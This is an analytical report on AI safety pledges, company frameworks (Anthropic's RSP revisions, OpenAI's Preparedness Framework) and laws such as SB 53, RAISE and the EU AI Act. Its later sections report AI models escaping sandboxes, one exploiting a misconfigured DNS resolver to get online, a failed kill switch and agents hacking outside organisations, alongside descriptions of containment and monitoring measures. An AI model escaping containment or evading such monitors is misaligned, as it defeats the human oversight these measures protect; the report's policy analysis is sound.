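This provides for much more checking than the Seoul commitments, under which a company only had to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". But the four layers include no threshold and no promise to stop, so an auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works perfectly while the company trains a model that its own Seoul framework, read strictly, would forbid.

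The agreement has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public and so would be the natural agency to pursue a broken promise. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

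The September text set no dates, but the companies accepted deadlines when they met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 3 December. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim to hold" a meeting of its board committee. The list of companies now includes SpaceX in place of xAI, for which Elon Musk signed in September.

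The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will hire them a month before the internal standards are due, so the auditors may have little to audit against at first. 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), relaying a report by the news site Semafor, noted that the meeting did not settle which "critical areas" the new controls must monitor. Each company writes its own standards and chooses its own auditor, and neither the four layers nor the December dates require it to publish the auditor's findings.

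Reports disagree about how firm the dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding but also says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary, which fits the September agreement better.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after the Washington meeting, King Charles III hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace for the launch of ten principles on AI. He had brought AI leaders together in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises policy discussions, then ran confidential talks on the text. British newspapers called the principles the King's "Machina Carta".

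The principles describe AI as an engine of human progress that should serve people and the environment. They include "prudence at the frontier", human accountability, and a fair sharing of the benefits and burdens, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reported that, under the principles, humans should stay responsible for the decisions with the greatest consequences. The principles also call for developers to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design".

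It is unclear who has signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement lists the same companies and Amazon, but only as participants in developing the principles. This is a serious defect in a pledge that relies entirely on reputation, because people cannot hold a company to the pledge unless they are sure it signed.

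The principles are voluntary and carry no penalties, and the foundation says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. According to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), their value is that critics may later quote them back at the companies. Specific promises would be easier to use this way, because a critic can show that a company missed the date for hiring an auditor, whereas almost any decision can be defended as "prudence".

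### New pledges and old ones

Companies and governments have not so far used a new pledge to review an earlier one. The clearest example is a sentence in the Seoul text that reaffirms a list of "current best practices", which repeats the eight White House commitments of 2023 in the same order and nearly the same words. Nine of the 16 companies in Seoul had already made those promises, seven in July 2023 and two that September. They made them again without reporting what they had done in the meantime, and the two governments did not ask for a report. Researchers published the low scores for protecting model weights more than a year later, and no government had asked for their assessment.

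The pattern continued after Seoul. The Paris summit did not examine the safety frameworks that companies had written for it. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, companies instead committed to publish data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. The Joint Commitment that followed covered internal controls and audits. Its four layers, as Mascellino describes them, do not refer to the safety frameworks, although all six signatories had published one.

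None of the later pledges cancels an earlier one. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and the Seoul text has no end date. Microsoft and Amazon therefore remain committed to their Seoul thresholds even though they did not join the Joint Commitment. But attention moves to the newest pledge, and the older one lapses in practice without an announcement.

This makes it hard to see when commitments weaken. A country's new climate target replaces an old one of the same kind, so analysts can tell whether it is stronger, as the International Energy Agency did for the 2025 round. Nobody can compare the Joint Commitment and the Seoul commitments this way, because the Joint Commitment adds auditors while the Seoul commitments have thresholds. A company can truthfully call each new pledge a step forward while doing less to fulfill the previous one.

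The meeting of 3 December is a partial exception. The same six companies returned to their agreement after nine weeks and added dates that it had lacked, which is closer to the Paris cycle than anything that followed Seoul. A company could take this further by asking its outside auditor to check whether the company has followed its published framework, including the thresholds, as well as whether its controls work. The agreement does not prevent or require this.

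## How Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their own safety limits

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, eight months before AI companies promised in Seoul to write such frameworks. In February 2026, it withdrew the framework's promise to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. By then, OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its own requirements if a rival behaved recklessly. Yet it was OpenAI that twice stopped training its most capable models in 2026.

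### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to act on its own. Each level had a list of safeguards, such as stronger protection of the model's weights. If a model's abilities required safeguards that were not yet in place, Anthropic would pause training until they were.

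The promise depended on testing models before they became dangerous. Anthropic would test whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It also wanted a sixfold safety margin, so if a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests had to flag it at 100. A model that just passed at 99 would be tested again by 396, well short of 600.

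Anthropic's one exception was that it might loosen the restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent catastrophe.

### Eight versions in under three years

The dated list of versions on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) had eight entries by late May 2026. METR's list has nine, so Anthropic has probably made another revision since.

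| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Looser testing rules; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard for ASL-3 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the promise to pause |
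| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for the company's trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy, it reported four ways it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had replaced the autonomy tests the policy specified without first changing the policy. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and in one area the company had not designed its tests around the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models significantly less safe.

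The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, because few outsiders would have discovered a test that was three days late. But the company responded to two of the four shortfalls by loosening the rules. It doubled the testing interval to six months, because the shorter one had forced teams to rush, and dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could yet predict a model's abilities that precisely.

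Version 2.0 also extended an exception for rogue states to ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since its models would add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, because Anthropic had found that dangerous abilities do not appear together in clear groups.

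Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard for ASL-3 so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that misuse of weapons knowledge was more likely to come from many users getting past a model's safeguards than from one employee stealing the weights. But it relaxed the standard only eight days before first putting ASL-3 into force, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

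### What version 3.0 removed

In October 2024 Anthropic still said it was keeping its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Keeping absolute risk low is now in the second category, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to that unilaterally.

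| Ability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helps expert teams make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Apply protections of the same strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument, to a standard that would hold against well-funded attackers |
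| Could sabotage an AI company's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe likelier | Report on its models' abilities, their behaviour and the monitoring of them | A strong argument that models will not do this |
| Automates or greatly speeds up the work of top research teams | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment checks and outside review | A strong argument that not even state-backed teams or the company's own chief executive could misuse the model catastrophically, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

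Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendation for known weapons and for sabotage. It states no such expectation for the deadliest weapons or for automated research, the cases in which the 2023 promise would have mattered most.

Anthropic also stopped listing the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". It says developers should instead make a convincing argument that a model is safe. This approach adapts better to changing technology, since nobody in 2023 could have known which controls a model in 2027 would need. But somebody has to judge whether the argument is convincing, while anyone with access can check whether a company has installed a listed control. Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree widely about what makes a good argument, and thinks that outside bodies with authority over all frontier developers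 should decide.

### A roadmap, risk reports and outside reviewers

Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments". It will grade its own progress publicly and try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals, launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

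The second new requirement is a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every model Anthropic offers to the public and any internal model that poses significant extra risk, including at least those it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model comes into use between reports, Anthropic must publish a discussion of it within 30 days. The report describes the dangers, the evidence and the safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Covering internal models is an improvement because a company can use its most dangerous model for months without releasing it.

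Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the risk is acceptable. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose the company's directors.

Outside reviewers get a nearly complete copy of a risk report and have 30 days to publish their comments. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can criticize the company and publish anything except confidential information. However, Anthropic must arrange a full review only if the report covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic decides whether a model meets that threshold. Version 3.2 gave the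 trust the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewer, which makes the requirement harder to avoid.

Another outside firm is to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures. Staff can read the unredacted risk reports and report violations anonymously. Anthropic gave up a limit but took on more reporting duties than any company had promised in Seoul.

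### Three promises about competitors

In an appendix, Anthropic says when its competitors' behaviour would still make it hold back.

If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

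If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can make the argument too.

If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to copy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

The first two promises do not cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Neither promise to delay applies then, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic also judges which situation it is in, and admits that it will often have too little evidence to be sure.

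The escalator clause in the 1930 London Naval Treaty similarly let a member exceed its limit, but the member was then bound by a new, higher one. When the promise to delay in Anthropic's appendix lapses, no weaker limit replaces it.

### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic's main reason is that stopping alone might make the world less safe. It argues that if one company paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its influence and its ability to study the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that a halt would help nobody if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the promise, which had not yet required it to stop.

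Anthropic's other reason is that the thresholds proved hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Its announcement of version 3.0 described the same problem in biology. Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so those tests could no longer rule out danger, but they could not prove it either, and a long laboratory trial had given ambiguous results.

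Critics answered that a company's promise to stop is worth having only if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt its business. Anthropic already had several strong rivals in 2023, so competition was no surprise, and other companies and legislators had used its policy as a model. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

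Defenders of the change, including Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the rewrite at Anthropic, reply that a limit gives a company a reason to persuade itself that it has not reached the limit. Someone who knows that reporting a breach will stop the company's main business will look hard for reasons not to report one. Without that consequence, the same person can write that a model poses a serious risk. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if competitors' models are no safer.

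The critics are right that Anthropic replaced an unconditional commitment with conditional ones, which is the open weakening of a pledge described at the start. Anthropic did not hide the change, and its rules allowed it. The defence is reasonable about incentives, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic could not have kept a limit alongside the reports. The old threshold for automated research was still useful in its last weeks, and being close to it was part of the reason Anthropic wrote its first risk reports. Anthropic could no longer comfortably rule out that its models had reached the threshold, so it had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for each stronger model, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

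Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Any company may do that without a policy.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and before the Paris summit OpenAI (2025) presented it as progress on its Seoul promises. The current *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds for each.

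At the High threshold, a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical threshold, a model could open up entirely new routes, so OpenAI also requires safeguards while it is developing the model. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards are needed. The company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

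OpenAI may lower these requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and may then make the change only if:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it announces the change publicly;
- its own safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

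The clause relies on the idea of marginal risk, the danger that one company adds to what already exists. If anyone can get weapons advice from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same request. This reasoning holds when the two models have similar abilities. If OpenAI's model gives better advice, the rival's lack of safeguards does not justify weakening OpenAI's, and the condition about overall risk should stop OpenAI from using the clause.

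The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the worst developer but allows it to become the second worst. If every company had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the most careless one. Even so, OpenAI's conditions are tighter than Anthropic's. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system, while Anthropic's promises to delay can lapse because it lacks evidence about its rivals.

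### The first pause, August 2026

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 began when models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited route, then checked the remaining jobs one by one.

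A second problem followed on 7 August, when OpenAI announced after tests of its upcoming model Astra that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. That level includes planning and carrying out new attacks on well-protected targets from a general instruction. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, and would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

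On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every run with access to tools. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones, and many other jobs were waiting for more secure systems.

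OpenAI also set a rule for when its monitoring system flags a probable breach of a critical security boundary. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. This is the clearest case of a company's written threshold slowing it down, but it also shows how much discretion the company had kept. Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI should halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August it slowed Astra down and stopped only the work that fell short. OpenAI decides when its safeguards are specified well enough, so an outsider could not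 establish that it had broken the rule.

### The second pause, September and October 2026

On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model got around the barriers between its training environment and the internet by exploiting a misconfigured DNS resolver, the service that translates website names into network addresses. It gained limited access. OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop it, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). The 30-minute rule was about a month old. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reported that the control meant to shut the model down did not work.

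OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear companies have to make, though OpenAI acknowledged that AI developers could not yet match the rigour of those industries. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after eleven days, when it had finished its investigation and improved its defences.

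These pauses weaken the argument that no company can realistically stop alone. OpenAI stopped twice in one summer and autumn, at what it called great cost, and no law or agreement between companies required it to. But it stopped for days or weeks, to fix faults that its engineers could identify. Anthropic's argument concerns a halt with no obvious end, while a company waits for safety methods that nobody has invented. OpenAI's experience is weak evidence of whether a company would accept that. The second pause also followed a security failure and was not caused by OpenAI's thresholds. Neither company's framework requires it to stop all frontier training after an escape.

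### The rules OpenAI adopted afterwards

On 18 November the company set out its new practices in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), the main ones are:

- OpenAI trains frontier models without a live internet connection. It isolates each job and cuts the training clusters off at the network level too.
- Its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of their isolation, reach the internet or contact other isolated agents, so that staff can find weaknesses first.
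- A central system called Control Room can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the machinery that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research jobs stop.
- If monitoring detects that a model has reached the real internet, the job pauses automatically and the security team receives an alert.
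- Training and release depend on a safety case. If a model does not meet the standard, OpenAI will pause training or delay the release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

The 35 seconds are counted from the stop order, so they do not include the time it takes to notice an escape. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI admitted a more capable model might still get through all of these barriers.

The automatic pause is a firmer rule than the thresholds because it depends on whether a model has reached the internet, not on a judgment of the model's abilities. But it covers only escapes that OpenAI detects, and OpenAI still sets the standard for a safety case and can revise that standard as freely as Anthropic revised its policy.

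Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work on site and talk to employees, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic's reviewers, by contrast, begin with a report that Anthropic has written about itself.

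## Laws that hold developers to frameworks they write themselves

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because it didn't need anyone else's approval. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that give legal weight to the frameworks developers write, so public authorities can now take action over these commitments.

All three laws use a FLOP figure as a trigger, and none sets a ceiling. A developer that trains a model with a hundred times that much compute has the same duties as one that barely passes the trigger.

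| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Revenue test for the full duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | None |
| Must the developer publish its framework? | Yes | Yes | A summary, "as necessary", if it signed the code of practice |
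| Is breaking the framework a violation in itself? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can change the trigger? | The legislature | The legislature | The European Commission |

### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025; full text in AGORA) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by moving compute out of the original training run. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

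A large developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The law lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks from models used only internally. The company decides what to do about each subject, so a framework with very high thresholds satisfies the law as well as one with low thresholds.

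A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The public cannot request the summaries sent to the office. Employees who work on catastrophic risks can report serious dangers to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate.

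Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition is narrow. Most kinds of incident must involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident did little damage and began during a test of hacking ability, so OpenAI could argue that the law did not require a report.

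A committee analysis from the California State Assembly shows that late amendments narrowed this definition and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum equals 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions, including the trigger. The legislature would have to pass a new law to change them.

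### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, printed in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53 almost word for word.

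New York's law is stricter in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider requiring more reports. It cannot change the trigger, but from 2028 it must publish a yearly report that includes any changes to the law it recommends.

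A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The law gives the office no power to refuse a statement on the ground that a model is dangerous, so the requirement is not a safety licence. A company that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus the costs it owes.

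The amendment also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also removed a rule, in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, that forbade large developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule was the closest either state came to making a developer hold back a model regardless of what its own framework allowed.

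### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model that passes the 10²⁵ trigger is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities of the "systemic risk" class. The Commission can also add models below that figure to the class. It must change the figure when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, and can do so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. This procedure is closer to the Montreal Protocol's adjustment clause than anything in the two American laws.

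Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The Act does not require them to write a framework. That requirement comes from a voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do not sign the code must show compliance in another adequate way. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission, although Meta refused to when the code came out in July 2025.

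The commitments listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* go beyond the American laws. A signatory sets criteria for acceptable risk, uses them to decide whether to continue developing or selling a model, and sends the European Commission's AI Office a report before putting the model on the market. It must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, according to the law firm Kennedys.

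The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a signatory can withdraw from the code at any time. Canada's target disappeared when it withdrew from Kyoto, but a company that leaves the code still has all its duties under the Act and loses only an accepted way of showing that it meets them.

Breaking one's own framework is therefore evidence of a violation of the Act, but not itself a violation. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission must take a company's code commitments into account when it sets a fine. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. The Commission can also require safeguards, or tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, even one that the company's own framework allowed.

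### When a developer deletes its pause clause

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to pause training if a model becomes able to automate AI research before certain safeguards are ready. On 1 March its tests show that a model can do this, and the safeguards are months away.

If the developer keeps training, it violates SB 53 and risks a penalty of up to $1 million, which is probably much less than a long pause would cost it. It can avoid even that risk by deleting the clause on 2 March, and it can then keep training while complying with its framework. It has 30 days after the change to publish the new framework and a justification. California does not have to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification, so "our competitors are not pausing" would be enough if it were true.

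It is unclear whether a company must still follow its old framework during the 30 days. Until 1 April, the public could be reading a promise that the company had already dropped. The attorney general could argue that a company must comply with the framework on its website until it replaces it. Any claim to be following the old text would also be a false statement, which SB 53 punishes separately. A careful company would publish the new version before acting on it.

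The result in New York would be the same. In Europe, a signatory would have to notify the AI Office of the new framework and be able to show why the remaining risk was acceptable. The Commission could reject the argument and require safeguards, so rewriting the framework would not be enough.

Something close to this happened when Anthropic removed its promise to pause, almost eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic published the new policy with its reasons, which is all the law requires for such a change. The law may not have applied to the promise, because Anthropic had written a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California and described its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the promise, as voluntary. Any company can likewise keep its cautious promises out of the document that the law covers.

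Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less and to word their promises vaguely, since vague promises are almost impossible to break. SaferAI found the frameworks vague before either American law was in force, and neither law rewards a company for being more precise.

The state laws still improve on the Seoul commitments, which carried no penalty for companies that signed and never published a framework. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it publishes no framework or ignores the one it published. SB 53 also bars a company from weakening its framework in secret, but it has no equivalent of the Paris ratchet, which expects each new pledge to be stronger than the last.

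### Enforcement in California

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The watchdog read the framework as requiring safeguards against a misbehaving model at that level, while OpenAI said they were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. A company that writes its own rules can also say afterwards what it meant by them, and a court would have to decide whether that interpretation was reasonable.

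After the Hugging Face incident, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

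California's attorney general calls OpenAI a public nuisance in the suit, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine about harm to the community, and it doesn't depend on what a company has promised. A nuisance claim can also cost a company far more than $1 million. Three paint makers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint. If the claim against OpenAI succeeds, older law will have given California more power over a developer than SB 53's penalty does.

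### Enforcement in Europe

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, as Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, recounts. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists what the Commission wanted to know. It asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' advice. The Commission did not name the companies. Such requests are the lowest of three steps, and the AI Office can go on to evaluate a model itself if the answers are not good enough, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

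In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or development before they go on the market, which seems to exclude a model that escapes during testing. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that come from development. If the exclusion applies, the strongest of the three laws will not cover a developer's most advanced models until the developer chooses to put them on the market.

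### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Reports at the end of September suggested that the FTC was about to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, Duball noted in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. Subpoenas are demands for evidence and do not mean that the FTC has accused either company of breaking the law.

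A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A developer that broke its published framework while claiming to follow it could fall under this rule, but one that openly deleted its commitment to pause and then kept training probably would not.

Unfairness is a broader test. It covers practices that cause substantial injury which customers cannot reasonably avoid and which the benefits do not outweigh. The FTC used it in 2004 when it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, of loosening its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data customers had already handed over. Those customers had relied on the old promise, but it would be harder to show that anyone had relied on a developer's promise to pause, especially if the people harmed had never used its models.

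The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of these rules. Instead, it seeks an order, often lasting 20 years, and can fine the company for violating it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. If an order included a developer's safety commitments, the company could no longer weaken them on its own, as it can under SB 53.

### Federal bills in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, and every bill still pending will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

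The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A company that deployed a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill does not require a passing result, so a developer could release a model that did badly. It would also have the department draw up options for stronger oversight.

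Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Neither the Anthropic draft nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cap the FLOP used in training.

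The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it, so a federal law with weaker duties could, depending on the scope of its pre-emption clause, end California's power to enforce the frameworks.

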